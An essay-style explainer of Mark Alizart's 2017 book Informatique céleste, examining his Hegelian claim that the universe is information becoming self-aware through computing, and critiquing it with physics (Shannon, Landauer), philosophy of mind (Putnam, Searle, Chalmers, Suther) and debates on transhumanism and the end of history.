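# Mark Alizart on artificial intelligence and thinking machines in Informatique céleste

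## What does Alizart mean by computing, and what has Hegel to do with it?

In *Informatique céleste* ("Celestial Computing"), a short book from 2017, the French philosopher Mark Alizart treats the universe as information and the computer as the latest stage in the universe's growing awareness of itself. He draws mainly on G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), the German philosopher who described all of nature and history as one process by which mind comes to know itself. Alizart thinks Hegel wrote a philosophy of information without having the vocabulary for it.

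Alizart came to the subject from the art world. The short biography in Fondation Vincent van Gogh Arles' *Mark Alizart* lists posts at the Palais de Tokyo, the Centre Pompidou and the French Ministry of Culture, and an earlier book, *Pop théologie* (2015), on the Protestant sources of postmodernity. Presses universitaires de France published both that book and *Informatique céleste*. In Zérodeux's *Mark Alizart*, an interview from around the time *Informatique céleste* appeared, he recalls bringing out the first book in French on the Jamaican-born media theorist Stuart Hall, with Eric Maigret and Eric Macé, in 2007. The English edition of Alizart's *Cryptocommunism* (2020) claims cryptocurrency for the left. A Catalan translation of the computing book, Alizart's *Informàtica celestial* (2024), has 150 pages.

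Alizart's introduction takes up an old idea in computer culture, that the computer is a god, or God a computer. Sébastien Bauer, who teaches philosophy at Toulouse Business School, quotes the passage in *El teu proper guia espiritual serà una intel·ligència artificial* (2017) ("Your next spiritual guide will be an artificial intelligence"), the second part of a long Catalan review in Quadern de les Idees. Alizart finds the idea in Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem*, in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, among the techno-hippies of the 1970s and in cyberpunk. He calls Wiener's essay the founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but it came out in 1964, sixteen years after Wiener's *Cybernetics*. He says the idea passes for naive or fetishistic because it has always lacked a philosophy to back it. He wants to supply one, a "digital ontology", which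 is an account of what exists that treats information as basic. Older accounts gave that role to substance, the lasting stuff underneath a thing's changing properties. He told Zérodeux that this philosophy is missing in France because French thinkers rejected cybernetics in the 1950s as a leftover of mechanistic thinking, and because a computer is now so nearly an extension of its user that the user no longer sees it.

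*Informatique* is the ordinary French word for computing, formed in the 1960s from *information* and *automatique*. Alizart uses it much more broadly. In the definition that Bauer quotes, it names the knowledge that the substance of the world is one. Electronic machines are secondary in this definition. Once people grasp this unity and fill their world with machines that process information, their self-consciousness becomes the universe's own, and they share it with the machines. Benoît Labourdette, a French artist and writer on digital culture, summarizes the thesis differently in *Is nature a computer system?* (2025), as the claim that nature is computing. The definition concerns what people know, while Labourdette's summary concerns what nature does. Somebody could also accept that everything is information while denying that everything computes, since a closed book contains information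 but computes nothing.

### Hegel's Spirit, and Alizart's version of it

Hegel's word *Geist* covers both "mind" and "spirit". His system has three stages. The first is Logic, the bare concepts (being, quantity, cause) that anything must fit to be thinkable. The second is nature, which has the same order, but scattered through space and time and without any awareness of it. In the third, Spirit, nature produces a creature that thinks, and over a long history this creature finds that the order in its thoughts is also the order in things.

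In Hegel's history, each form of life breaks down through a conflict of its own making, and the next keeps what worked. His best-known example is a master who forces a servant to recognise him, but finds the recognition worthless because he despises the servant's opinion. The servant's side of the story matters for a book about machines, because he works on things and sees his own mind in the shapes he gives them.

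Bauer retells the story as religion. Spirit turns itself into the world, and human beings wake up in it lonely, like adolescents who have lost the easy unity of childhood. Art, law, religion and philosophy each bring mind and world a little closer, but each falls short. In the last part of the review, Quadern de les Idees' *La filosofia ha mort?* (2017) ("Is philosophy dead?"), Bauer takes up Michel Onfray's jibe that Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* tells the same story as Luther's Bible. Many Hegel scholars would object, because they read Spirit as something people do together when they give each other reasons and hold each other to rules, with no cosmic person behind it. Urbanomic's *Reengineering Philosophy*, which presents a different attempt to join Hegel to artificial intelligence, takes from him the idea that *Geist* can be defined only by what it does. Alizart needs the cosmic Hegel,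 because if Spirit is only a human practice, the universe has no story for computers to complete.

In Bauer's summary, Alizart replaces Hegel's idea with information. Information takes on material form and organises itself, first as elementary particles, then as atoms, molecules, larger bodies, plants and animals. Eventually an animal becomes aware of itself, then of its surroundings, then of itself as part of the whole. On this reading, Hegel anticipated quantum physics (matter consists of information), relativity (time and space are powers) and thermodynamics (order and information are the same).

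"Ahead of" gives Hegel too much credit. He died 34 years before Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy". Relativity's addition to earlier discussions of space and time is a set of equations for how much the readings of two clocks will differ, and nobody could derive those equations from Hegel. The resemblances may still be good ones, but only a reader who already knows the physics can see them.

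In a passage that Bauer quotes, Alizart comes close to a proof. If the universe is nothing but information, he writes, then its destiny is to become conscious of itself, since self-consciousness is the highest and "the most stable" form of the identity of thought and being. The weak step is the claim of stability. A physical system left alone settles into its state of highest entropy, which is uniform and featureless. A conscious animal is about as far from that state as matter gets, and it stays that way only as long as it has food. Alizart could mean stability in some logical sense, as in a thought that no longer contradicts itself, but then it is unclear why particles should tend toward it.

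Alizart sees computers as a better home for Spirit. In a passage Bauer quotes from the eighth chapter, Spirit's purpose is to put itself into a form that escapes death, and that form is language, or pure information. Machines enlarge the memory of language, multiply contacts between minds and finally turn language itself into a world one can move about in, the virtual. Labourdette (2023), in *Nature of reality in the digital age*, quotes the same theme from a little later in the chapter, where the source code of machines becomes law and symbols now carry out what they express. For example, a printed rule against travelling without a ticket needs an inspector to enforce it, whereas a ticket gate's program keeps the gate shut to anyone without one.

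### Parmenides, Heraclitus and the bit

Ontology began with a disagreement between Parmenides and Heraclitus. Parmenides, in the early fifth century BC, held that what is, is, that what is not, is not, and that any talk in between is nonsense. Heraclitus held that everything flows and that things both are and are not. According to Bauer, Alizart wants to reconcile the defenders of substance, from Parmenides to Thomas Aquinas, with its opponents, from Heraclitus to Gilles Deleuze.

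Bauer explains the settlement in his own words rather than the book's. A computer scientist agrees with Parmenides that a digit is either 1 or 0, and with Heraclitus that this is only a notation and the world is not like that. It supports Parmenides that such a poor notation, in long enough strings, takes science further than Heraclitus's half-poetic sentences ever did. But Heraclitus is right in that the strings work as long as people use them to model the flux and give up the claim to explain it. Suppose a thermometer logs the temperature once a minute in eight binary digits. More digits and more frequent readings will bring the log as close to the afternoon's real temperature as anyone likes, but that temperature still does not consist of digits.

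The related physics also comes from Bauer. In his account, atoms reduce to probabilities, and solid things look permanent for the same reason that casinos make money. The total of millions of dice hardly varies, even though each die is unpredictable.

Bauer's peace treaty is sensible, but much weaker than what Alizart needs. If 0 and 1 are a language for describing things, nothing follows about what the things are. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whom the philosopher Gaetano Chiurazzi quotes, makes a bolder claim. For Chaitin the world really is discrete, a matter of zeros and ones, and "everything is algorithm" replaces the old Pythagorean "everything is number". This digital ontology would be false if space or time turned out to be continuous. The research programme Antikythera is more careful. It presumes that computation "was discovered as much as it was invented", but also grants,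 in line with Bauer's treaty, that a computational model reduces its object as a map reduces a territory. Alizart sides with Chaitin when he writes that the universe is only information.

A more Hegelian reading of the two digits would take 1 as being and 0 as nothing. Bauer names the *Science of Logic* as the classic from which Alizart works, and that book starts from this same quarrel. Hegel argues that pure being, which has no properties, is indistinguishable from nothing. Thought slides from one to the other, and he calls this movement becoming. He credits Parmenides with the idea of pure being and Heraclitus with that of becoming. Bits work differently, because engineers leave a wide voltage gap between 0 and 1 so that neither can slide into the other. If a computer has anything like Hegel's becoming, it lies in the step from one state to the next, which a clock governs.

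Bauer also concludes that a digital ontology must abandon substance for good. Alizart's own wording is less clear-cut, since his definition of *informatique* refers to the world's substance, and his closing chapter rejects only an "indifferent" Substance in which individuals dissolve. He wants a reconciliation in which each person emerges as a Subject. He takes this idea from Hegel, who asks philosophers in the preface to the *Phenomenology* to grasp the true as Subject as well as Substance. Alizart therefore keeps a single substance, which he says can come to know itself.

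### From Pascal's wheels to DNA

Alizart draws on the history of machines, which Labourdette retells, for the claim that nature computes. In 1642 Blaise Pascal built a calculator out of gears. When a wheel passes 9, it moves the next wheel on by one, so adding 5 to 7 leaves a 2 and carries the 1 without the user having to do it, as they would on an abacus. In a 1703 text, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz set out arithmetic in base 2, where five is written 101 and the addition table has four entries. A machine that uses base 2 has to distinguish only two positions instead of ten, so it makes far fewer mistakes.

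Charles Babbage contributed the punched card, which he borrowed from the Jacquard loom. Cards carried data into the machine, which could put its results on new cards and read them back in. Labourdette attributes these cards to the difference engine, but they belong to Babbage's later design, the Analytical Engine, which he never finished. The error affects Labourdette's philosophical contrast between Pascal's machine, which is "full" because its one job is built into the gears, and Babbage's, which has an emptiness at the centre that any content can fill. Only the Analytical Engine fits that second description. Ada Lovelace saw what its design implied, and in her notes of 1843 she set out the steps by which it could compute a series of numbers and suggested that it might work on musical notes as readily as on quantities.

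Then comes genetics. DNA is a sequence of four bases, A, C, T and G, that cells copy and act on, and from this Alizart concludes, in Labourdette's telling, that machines mimic the principles of the living. (Labourdette adds that atoms too are empty in the middle, which is a play on a word.)

"Mimic" cannot be historically right, because Babbage took his cards from silk weaving and nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953. John von Neumann's work offers a better argument. In the late 1940s he asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. He found that it needs a description of itself, which it must use twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as a text to copy without reading it. Cells turned out to use DNA in both these ways, so engineering and biology share a structure here that neither copied from the other. George Dyson, whom Labourdette quotes, makes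 the related remark that the stored-program computer did away with the difference between numbers that mean things and numbers that do things.

The structure does not extend to every detail of a body, as Labourdette has it, since identical twins have different fingerprints. Nor does it extend to a stone, which holds no description of itself and has no machinery to read one. The case for cells is good, but Alizart's ladder begins with particles. Labourdette (2026), in *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, places him under a "continuist" reading, on which digital technology extends processes already at work in living things. The evidence can support this more limited claim.

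### Can a computer's clock reverse entropy?

"Information" has had an exact meaning since 1948, when the American engineer Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication. Take a source that sends one of several messages, each with a probability p. The average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible messages. For a fair coin each side has p = 0.5, the logarithm of 0.5 is −1, and H is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152 and tails 0.1 × 3.322, which makes about 0.47 bits. The bent coin tells an observer less because the observer could mostly guess. If the four bases of DNA were equally likely, each would carry 2 bits, and the three billion of a human genome would fit into about 750 megabytes. A random string of the same length, which would build nothing at all, scores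 exactly the same. Shannon left meaning out on purpose.

Shannon called H "entropy" because physics already had a formula of the same form. The probabilities in the physics formula are those of a system's microscopic arrangements, and a constant converts the result into joules per degree. High entropy means very many arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see, which is roughly what people mean by disorder.

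This is a problem for the claim that order and information are identical. In Shannon's sense, the most disordered source carries the most information. &&&'s *Shannon's Demon* (2022) opens with a black hole as an "information sponge" that swallows surrounding structure while its interior moves towards maximum entropy. Bauer explains Alizart by saying that entropy and information are equivalent, so that to see is to catch photons from a sun that is wearing out. But information cannot be identical to both order and disorder. The usual solution is to distinguish the information an observer has, which goes with order, from the information the observer lacks, which entropy measures. The passages Bauer quotes do not make this distinction.

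Alizart's boldest claim is about time. In a passage on the end of history, he contrasts the time people merely undergo, which brings disorder, with a time they make for themselves. He says this second time "reverses entropy" (*inverteix l'entropia*, in Bauer's Catalan) and identifies it with the clock time of a computer. In a modern computer, the clock is an electrical signal that pulses billions of times a second. A quartz crystal vibrating millions of times a second sets the pace, and a circuit multiplies its frequency. The signals settle between pulses, and the memory cells take their new values together on the pulse. The contrast therefore has some basis, because change inside the machine happens in step and anyone can run the same sequence again.

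In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated whether entropy runs backwards in a computer. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 with equal probability has one bit of entropy. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy, so the cell becomes more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost. They gain it as heat, much as a refrigerator cools its inside while giving off heat at the back. The minimum is kT ln 2 per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Real chips give off thousands of times more, and the clock signal uses a good share of their power.

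Landauer's limit applies to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid erasure by keeping enough of a record to run every step backwards, which lowers the minimum energy it needs towards zero. Even in this case, the best for Alizart that physics allows, entropy stays level rather than falling.

The amount of order people store in computers is also tiny on the scale of physics. Melting one gram of ice raises its entropy by about 10²³ bits, equal to the capacity of about sixteen trillion one-gigabyte drives. The power stations that run the computers, meanwhile, produce large amounts of disorder.

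Bauer offers a softer reading, in which people are about to produce change instead of suffering it. His own examples are nuclear fusion, electronic music and a prototype that makes protein from carbon dioxide, all of which need a supply of energy. The reading may well be right about how people live with time, but it no longer has anything to do with the second law. Alizart himself later brought energy back into his account. He told an interviewer in 421's *Money is the information index of this system* that an economy collects and distributes energy to its moving parts, and that one must add information to this.

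## Does a computer think, on this view?

Alizart's definition of *informatique*, which Bauer translates in Quadern de les Idees, ends with the claim that human beings share with their machines a consciousness that belongs to matter itself. Alizart gives no argument for this in the passage, which comes from his introduction, but the others in Bauer's review contain the materials for one:

1. The world consists of information.
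2. Thought is information that has become aware of itself.
3. Computers process information.
4. So computers take part in thought.

The conclusion follows only if "take part" is meant in a very weak sense. Wine is fermented grape juice, and a press handles grape juice, so a press takes part in winemaking, but it doesn't follow that the press contains wine. To show that a computer thinks, Alizart would have to add that the information inside it becomes aware of itself, which is the point in dispute. Step 1 also makes step 3 less significant, because if everything consists of information, then rivers and kettles process it too.

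### Who does the thinking?

Alizart could be using "share" to mean either that each machine thinks, as each person does, or that a single thinker, the universe, thinks through people and machines together. The first is like two people sharing the flu, where each of them is ill, and the second is like two people sharing one bank account.

Most of what Bauer quotes supports the single thinker. In the introduction, human self-consciousness reaches a new level once the machines arrive. In a passage from the last part of the review in Quadern de les Idees, Alizart calls it a privilege to live in the age of computers because the world is waking up and thinking itself, and he says this self-consciousness arises in humanity. He also tells philosophers to become computer scientists and build machines, so that a universe that wants to become conscious of itself "through man" can do so. The phrase "through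 man" would be out of place if the machines thought for themselves.

Bauer's summary suggests the same. He traces a line from Thales, who knew that the universe is one whole, through the Essenes and the Buddha, who knew that they were part of it, to modern physics and finally to computing. In his account, computing lets people produce an ever more accurate image of the universe, with computers drawing it and people looking at it.

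The evidence on the other side is weaker. Drawing on the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, Alizart calls a tool an attempt to give consciousness to a thing. This description also covers flint arrowheads, although it sounds like a claim about individual machines. Bauer also says Alizart predicts a "planetary intellect", partly natural and partly artificial, in which men and women remain mortal individuals. He does not say that machines become individuals in it.

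The two readings give different answers about actual machines. Bauer mentions Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and whose next version beat him a year later. That version examined about 200 million positions a second and scored each one. If each machine has to think for itself, step 2 requires Deep Blue to have been aware of itself. It had almost no information about itself except which pieces were its own and how much time it had left, so by Alizart's definition it did not think. Bonanni (2025), in *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, says that calling such machines intelligent reduces intelligence to calculation. If the universe is the thinker, asking whether Deep Blue thought is like asking whether one brain cell did, and its contribution was whatever people learned about chess from it.

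A present-day language model is a harder case. It learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and each piece of text it produces becomes input for the next. It can describe itself and correct its own mistakes. The philosopher Jensen Suther, in *Hegel against the machines* (2023), recalls that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published a conversation with the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2022 and declared it sentient. Anyone who holds that individual machines think has to decide whether Lemoine was right. They can't decide this from the transcript, because a model that has learned from human writing about inner life will produce similar writing whether or not it has an inner life.

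If the universe is the thinker, Lemoine was wrong to look for one in a language model. The model fits Alizart's eighth chapter rather well as an enlarged memory of language that people can now question. It belongs to the universe's thinking in the way a library does, though it is far more active. But suppose a model finds a proof and nobody reads it. The thought has already occurred if individual machines think, but if the universe thinks only through people, it doesn't occur until a mathematician reads the proof. It is odd for the universe's self-knowledge to depend on that.

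A more basic difficulty is that Alizart has to explain why self-consciousness passes from the part to the whole when a toothache does not. A physicist who understands the Big Bang is part of the universe, so in some sense the universe understands the Big Bang. In the same sense, the universe has a toothache when a person does. Alizart could answer that the physicist's thought is about the whole universe, whereas a toothache is about a tooth. But a map on a wall in Lyon may be about the whole of France, and nobody thinks it makes France aware of its own geography.

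### What does a stone lack?

If everything is information, then even a stone warming in the sun processes information. Philosophers raised a version of this objection well before Alizart's book, against the idea that having a mind means running the right program.

Hilary Putnam helped to found that idea in the 1960s but turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, for four minutes. The atoms of a warming stone never return to exactly the same arrangement, so its arrangements in minutes one and three can be labelled "A", and those in minutes two and four "B", without conflict. By this loose standard, the stone has run the program. The same method works for longer programs, with a longer list of labels. John Searle made a similar argument in 1990 about the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern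 among them must match the word processor WordStar. He concluded that physics alone never makes anything a computer, and that a thing becomes one when people treat it as one.

This is a bigger problem for Alizart than having to count some stones as thinkers, because if computing depends on users, nature cannot have been computing before users existed.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He pointed out that a program is a set of rules about what would happen as well as a record of what did. The program specifies which state the computer would have entered if someone had pressed a different key. Putnam's labels cover only what actually happened in those four minutes.

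Chalmers noticed that this demand is still too weak, because a stone with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any program that takes no input. So he also required internal structure. The state of a real program has many parts, such as the contents of thousands of memory cells. Each must correspond to a separate part of the physical object, and those physical parts must affect one another as the program's rules require, which the parts of a stone don't do. In a word processor, for example, pressing a key changes the cell that stores a letter, and what appears on the screen depends on that cell.

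This seems the right answer to Putnam and Searle, and Alizart should welcome it, because it makes running a program a physical fact. But it does not give him all he needs. Chalmers allows that a stone runs some trivial program, perhaps one with a single state, so "nature computes" can be true without distinguishing a stone from a thinker. Chalmers distinguishes them by their organisation, holding that anything with the right causal structure, whether of neurons or silicon, has a mind. That would be a reason to think that a particular machine thinks, but it does not depend on the claim that the world is made of information or that the universe thinks through people.

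Alizart names a further condition, consciousness of self, but he leaves open how a process comes to meet it. The history of machines that Labourdette retells suggests that a process meets it through a loop, like the one in Babbage's design. But loops are common. A thermostat, for example, switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it measures.

Self-description is weak evidence of self-consciousness. Bauer opens the last part of his review with a stage show at a 2017 technology congress in Hong Kong, where a robot called Sophia introduced itself as a robot. The statement was true, yet Bauer compares the dialogue to surrealist automatic writing. Bacteria also have a self-description, in their DNA, but few people would call them self-conscious.

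Alizart's account of tools does better, at least at distinguishing tools from stones. A tool, he says, is knowledge that someone has put into an object. Bauer's example is the Levallois technique, in which Neanderthals prepared a block of stone in a set order so that a flake of the shape they wanted would come off. The toolmaker had to have the point in mind before striking, so a Levallois point does differ from a pebble, but the foresight was the toolmaker's. A computer goes further than the flint because it carries out the instructions people put into it. Even so, the phrase "attempt to give consciousness" does not specify what would count as success.

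Hegel had a more demanding test. In his story of the master and the servant, nobody becomes fully self-conscious without recognition from someone whose opinion counts. Alizart could have used this test to say that a machine thinks once it and people can hold each other to what they have said. In the quoted passages he doesn't apply it to machines, so he names the difference between thinking and other processing but gives no way to tell which machines think.

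### Does thinking require life?

Suther also works from Hegel, and asks what a thing must be like for anything to matter to it. He was a junior fellow at Harvard when the Blog of the APA republished his essay as *What Hegel Has to Teach Us about AI* (2023). The essay begins with the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that an intelligent being has a body, has needs, and is in a situation where some things are relevant and others are not. A driver can tell a traffic jam from an open road because they want to get somewhere.

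Suther thinks Dreyfus never explained how the body that has needs relates to the biological one, and that Hegel did. On Hegel's account, an organism maintains itself, its parts exist for the sake of the whole, and its purpose does not depend on any designer's ideas. Iron rusts when wet without intending to, whereas a lion takes a gazelle as prey and a distant tree as a place to rest, because a lion can flourish or fail to.

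Suther therefore argues that, if Hegel is right, nobody can produce artificial intelligence without also producing artificial life. A mind like a human one would need more than life, he says, because humans live by shared norms that they can question and revise. A person who drives, for example, is aware of driving and tries to do it well, in a way that other road users could accept. Suther's case is against present systems, whose objectives, he says, always derive from the ends of their programmers, and it does not rule out a thinking machine in the future.

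That last claim is too simple for language models. Developers choose the training, but it also produces habits that no developer chose or foresaw. Suther could fairly answer that a habit is not a need. There is a larger gap in his text where he states that intelligence first arose with life and concludes that only living things can have it. Flight first arose in insects, but aeroplanes can fly without being alive. The argument about what matters to a creature is stronger, because a chess program gives a lost position a low score but is not harmed by losing.

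Alizart's best reply is that the single thinker already includes living things. People bring the needs and purposes, and machines extend what people can do. Suther himself ends with a similar view, calling for artificial intelligence to be treated as an "inorganic extension" of actual intelligence and not as its competitor. Labourdette suggests a different reply when he follows the historian Yuval Noah Harari in imagining that mechanical beings might one day count as living, and offers the pacemaker as a first step. The pacemaker is a poor example because it keeps its wearer alive, but it doesn't matter to the pacemaker whether its own battery runs out.

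Alizart's better reply is to grant Suther that machines by themselves do not think, but he can do so only by relying on the part of his reading of Hegel that Suther rejects. Like many Hegel scholars, Suther finds no cosmic mind in Hegel. He also calls the emergence of life contingent, meaning that it might not have happened, and a universe that might never have contained life was not destined to become conscious.

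### Is "conscious machine" a misuse of words?

Some French philosophers of technology thought the question was a mistake. Anne Alombert discusses two of them in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), an essay for the online review La Vie des idées. One of them, Gilbert Simondon, criticised the myth of the robot as a double of man in his *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* (1958). In this myth, people imagine that a machine has a soul and a separate life, although people designed it, built it and use it.

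The complaint about words comes from Georges Canguilhem, the historian of science who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects. In a 1980 lecture on the brain and thought, he listed "conscious brain", "conscious machine", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence" as improper expressions. Scientists had used such comparisons legitimately, as models to guide research. Advertising then turned them into clichés, and Canguilhem thought they now served to hide decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine. Alombert concludes that it is better to ask how the automation of writing will affect human minds than whether machines will think.

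Canguilhem's list surprisingly includes "conscious brain", so his objection cannot be just that machines are made of the wrong material. Presumably he means that consciousness belongs to a person rather than a brain, much as a person, not a leg, goes for a walk. Alizart can accept a good deal of this. If the universe thinks through people and machines together, no machine is conscious by itself, and there is no robot double. Simondon even held that machines contain human gestures, fixed in working structures, which is very close to Alizart's idea of a tool as knowledge in an object. Unlike some French thinkers, Simondon did not dismiss cybernetics, and he helped to organise a 1962 colloquium on information at Royaumont, where Wiener spoke.

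Alizart could also say that words change meaning, but this helps him less than it seems to. Well into the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. People easily accepted the word for a machine because anyone could check that the machine got the same sums right, but nobody knows how to make the equivalent check for consciousness.

Alizart has no good reply to Canguilhem's point about decisions. Attributing consciousness to the universe instead of the machine makes it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. When a bank's program refuses someone a loan, somebody at the bank approved the rules or the model it applies, but a philosophy in which the universe does the thinking gives the applicant no reason to look for that person.

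## How does Alizart answer the fear of computers?

Alizart argues that human beings have mixed themselves with their tools for as long as they have existed, so there was never a pure humanity for computers to spoil. Many people who fear computers imagine machines crossing a border into human territory, and he replies that no such border ever existed. He also gives computers the place in history that believers reserved for salvation, so he treats the scale of the change they bring as a reason for hope.

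### The child with edited cells

Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond the limits of the species, including ageing and death. In a passage that Sébastien Bauer quotes in Quadern de les Idees, Alizart argues against them with the example of a child who has an immune disease. Doctors save the child by injecting the child's own cells after an algorithm has modified their genetic code. Alizart calls this child "synthetic" and already more than a man, yet still a child, because nothing stands above man. For him, man is the synthesis of a living creature with something else. That was once a stone, which became a tool, or pure information, which became language. Now it is nature's own language, and Alizart thinks this changes nothing. He concludes that there are syntheses but no transhumanism.

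In Bauer's account of prehistory, the genus *Homo* split from the other apes when it began to use tools, and its hands, teeth and brain then evolved in surroundings it had already altered. People who inject themselves with nanobots or connect their neurons to silicon would therefore be doing what *Homo* has always done. The dates are a little off. The worked stones from Lomekwi in Kenya that Sonia Harmand and colleagues described in 2015 are 3.3 million years old, about half a million years older than the earliest known fossils of *Homo*. This partly helps Alizart, since it suggests that toolmaking came first and gave rise to human beings. But it also means that joining oneself to a tool is not enough to make a creature human.

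Alizart's denial that transhumanism exists is false if taken literally, because the movement has organisations, journals and donors. Labourdette, who likes Alizart's book, treats the fusion of people and machines for the sake of immortality as a real project, but would rather put the effort into everyday political and ethical choices. Alizart must mean that the project leads nowhere beyond humanity. He is still closer to the transhumanists than his denial suggests, since his Spirit seeks a form that escapes death. The main difference is that he doesn't promise individuals the escape from death that some people seek through cryonics.

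### Could anything count as a loss?

Alizart's definition counts as human whatever results from such joining. If an employer fitted its staff with an implant that stopped them feeling bored, they would be as human by this definition as the cured child. Calling the result human can't reassure anyone, because he could say the same of any change.

The best defence of Alizart is that he is only saying what kind of creature a human being is, not what is good for it. This seems right, but it doesn't answer most of the fear, because a technology can harm people without making them any less human. In a trial that began in Paris in 1999, Alain Fischer, Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and colleagues treated boys born without a working immune system by adding a healthy copy of a gene to their cells. The treatment worked for most of them, and nobody doubted that they were still human, but four later developed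 leukaemia because the new gene had landed near one that can cause cancer. One of the four died.

Leroi-Gourhan, Alizart's own source on tools, saw that they could also diminish their users. In *Le Geste et la Parole* (1964–65) he imagined a toothless future humanity that lies down all day and presses buttons with what remains of its front limbs. He also thought that people who no longer have to think with their fingers lack part of human thought. So someone can believe that tools made human beings and still worry about what tools will do to them.

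Bauer compares Alizart with Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, whose *Oration on the Dignity of Man* he dates to 1386, a century too early. Bauer says Pico sees man as a link between the spiritual and material worlds. Pico mentions this idea but finds it insufficient. He argues instead that God gave Adam no fixed nature and let him choose one, so that Adam could rise towards the angels or sink to the beasts. Pico's human being is about as open as Alizart's but, unlike Alizart's, can make the wrong choice.

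Alizart does have one measure of better and worse. In the book's conclusion, which Bauer translates in Quadern de les Idees, he takes up St Paul's phrase about living "in the Spirit", which for him means living so that the universe grows more conscious of itself and the total amount of information increases. By this measure, burning a library would be a loss, but a secret police opening a file on every citizen would be a gain. Hegel had a better measure, which is whether people can recognise their own will in what they do and in the institutions they live under. Neither the worker with the implant nor the citizen with the file can do this. Alizart similarly demands that each person emerge as a Subject, and he could have used this demand to tell good syntheses from bad ones.

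### An end of history with work left to do

Hegel's readers have long argued about what the end of history would mean. Bauer lists an empire like Napoleon's for Hegel, communism for Marx, and the liberal, consumerist West after the fall of the Berlin Wall for Francis Fukuyama. Alizart thinks people were wrong to identify the end of history with liberal democracy and its "last men" absorbed in consumption and spectacle. "Last men" is Nietzsche's phrase for people who want only comfort. In Alizart's view, history ends when the information society arrives, with a great deal still to be done.

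Alizart writes that "science" succeeds philosophy and that this science is the making of computers, so he calls on philosophers to build machines. He has some support in Hegel, who hoped in the preface to the *Phenomenology* that philosophy could drop the name "love of knowing" and become actual knowing. But Hegel used "science" to mean his own system of philosophy, not engineering.

In the conclusion, Alizart says André Malraux was right that the twenty-first century would be spiritual, although Malraux denied having made the prediction. Alizart explains that it will be the century of Spirit, and therefore of computing. He argues that only computing can keep the promise, shared by the great religions and utopias, to reconcile words with things, the living with the dead, and humans with non-humans. In Bauer's account, religion had the right goal and could tell the story, but it commanded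 people from outside ("do this, don't do that"), and by forcing consciences it drove more and more people away.

A pessimist could accept nearly all of this description. Machines spread into everything, old ways of thinking end, and individuals find themselves inside something much larger that they don't control. The pessimist sees this as doom, but Alizart follows the Christian story, in which the end of the world is good news for those who belong to the next one. Someone who fears computers is like a reader who stops at the Crucifixion and misses the Resurrection. In Bauer's retelling, humanity will one day step outside time and become a collective God, and its members, still mortal, will finally understand how someone could be both man and God.

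Bauer's account of Hegel contains an explanation of the fear. Lucifer suffers because he doesn't understand that he is part of God, and people suffer in the same way when they take their own consciousness for the beginning and end of everything. This kind of vanity may explain why some people fear computers, but the danger could still be real.

### A fourth blow to human pride?

Emilia-Andreea Motoranu, writing in 2025, credits Alizart with the idea that thinking machines are a fourth blow to humanity's self-love, after the three that Freud described in a 1917 essay. In Freud's account, Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put human beings among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the ego is not master in its own house. Alizart's original passage and its date could not be traced, so the attribution is Motoranu's. The idea is older than *Informatique céleste*.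 The historian Bruce Mazlish wrote about a "fourth discontinuity", between humans and machines, in 1967, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi gave Alan Turing the fourth place after Freud in a 2014 book.

The comparison with Copernicus also fits *Informatique céleste* badly. If machines are conscious too, people do lose their monopoly on consciousness. But Alizart also says that the universe wakes up in humanity, which comes closer to undoing Copernicus's work than to continuing it. A Hegelian could perhaps reconcile the two by saying that people lose their special place as the only thinkers and gain a larger one as the universe's way of thinking, but it would then be odd to call the change a blow, since it leaves people much better off.

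Nicolas Bonanni, a French critic of technology, draws on a less consoling account of the same injury. He recalls that in 1942 the philosopher Günther Anders described the "Promethean shame" people feel at the humiliating quality of the things they have made. Bonanni adds that anyone who agrees to be measured on the same scale as computers, even at the top of it, may be second tomorrow, as Kasparov was. This seems to describe the injury better than Freud's list does, because people chose to build Deep Blue, while Copernicus, Darwin and Freud claimed to have discovered what had always been true.

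### A Bible for computer scientists

Bauer finds the book brilliantly written and solid on Hegel, but he calls it a work of rational theology, which tries to reach by argument what religion teaches by revelation. In Quadern de les Idees, he points out that for the early Greek thinkers "history" meant inquiry, which they used to test myths. Religion instead tells a single story in which Providence leads from the Creation to the Judgement. Bauer places Alizart in this religious tradition, alongside Eusebius of Caesarea, who wrote the first Christian history of the world. He also compares him with the sects that announce a new date whenever the old one passes: Marx corrects Hegel, Fukuyama corrects Marx, and now Alizart corrects Fukuyama. Bauer would rather see human beings as a potential than as characters in a play somebody has already written. He asks whether people couldn't face their power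 to create, which is also a power to destroy, without an apocalypse.

Alizart could accept the resemblance to the sects. He says openly that computing completes religion, and a theory may have religious origins and still be true. Kepler thought the heavens were an image of the Trinity, but he was right that the planets move in ellipses. Bauer's own list of critical thinkers includes Descartes, who offered proofs of God's existence. The comparison with the sects still damages Alizart's case because it is hard to think of an observation that would show him the universe has no destiny. Kepler's ellipses, by contrast, could have failed to match Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars.

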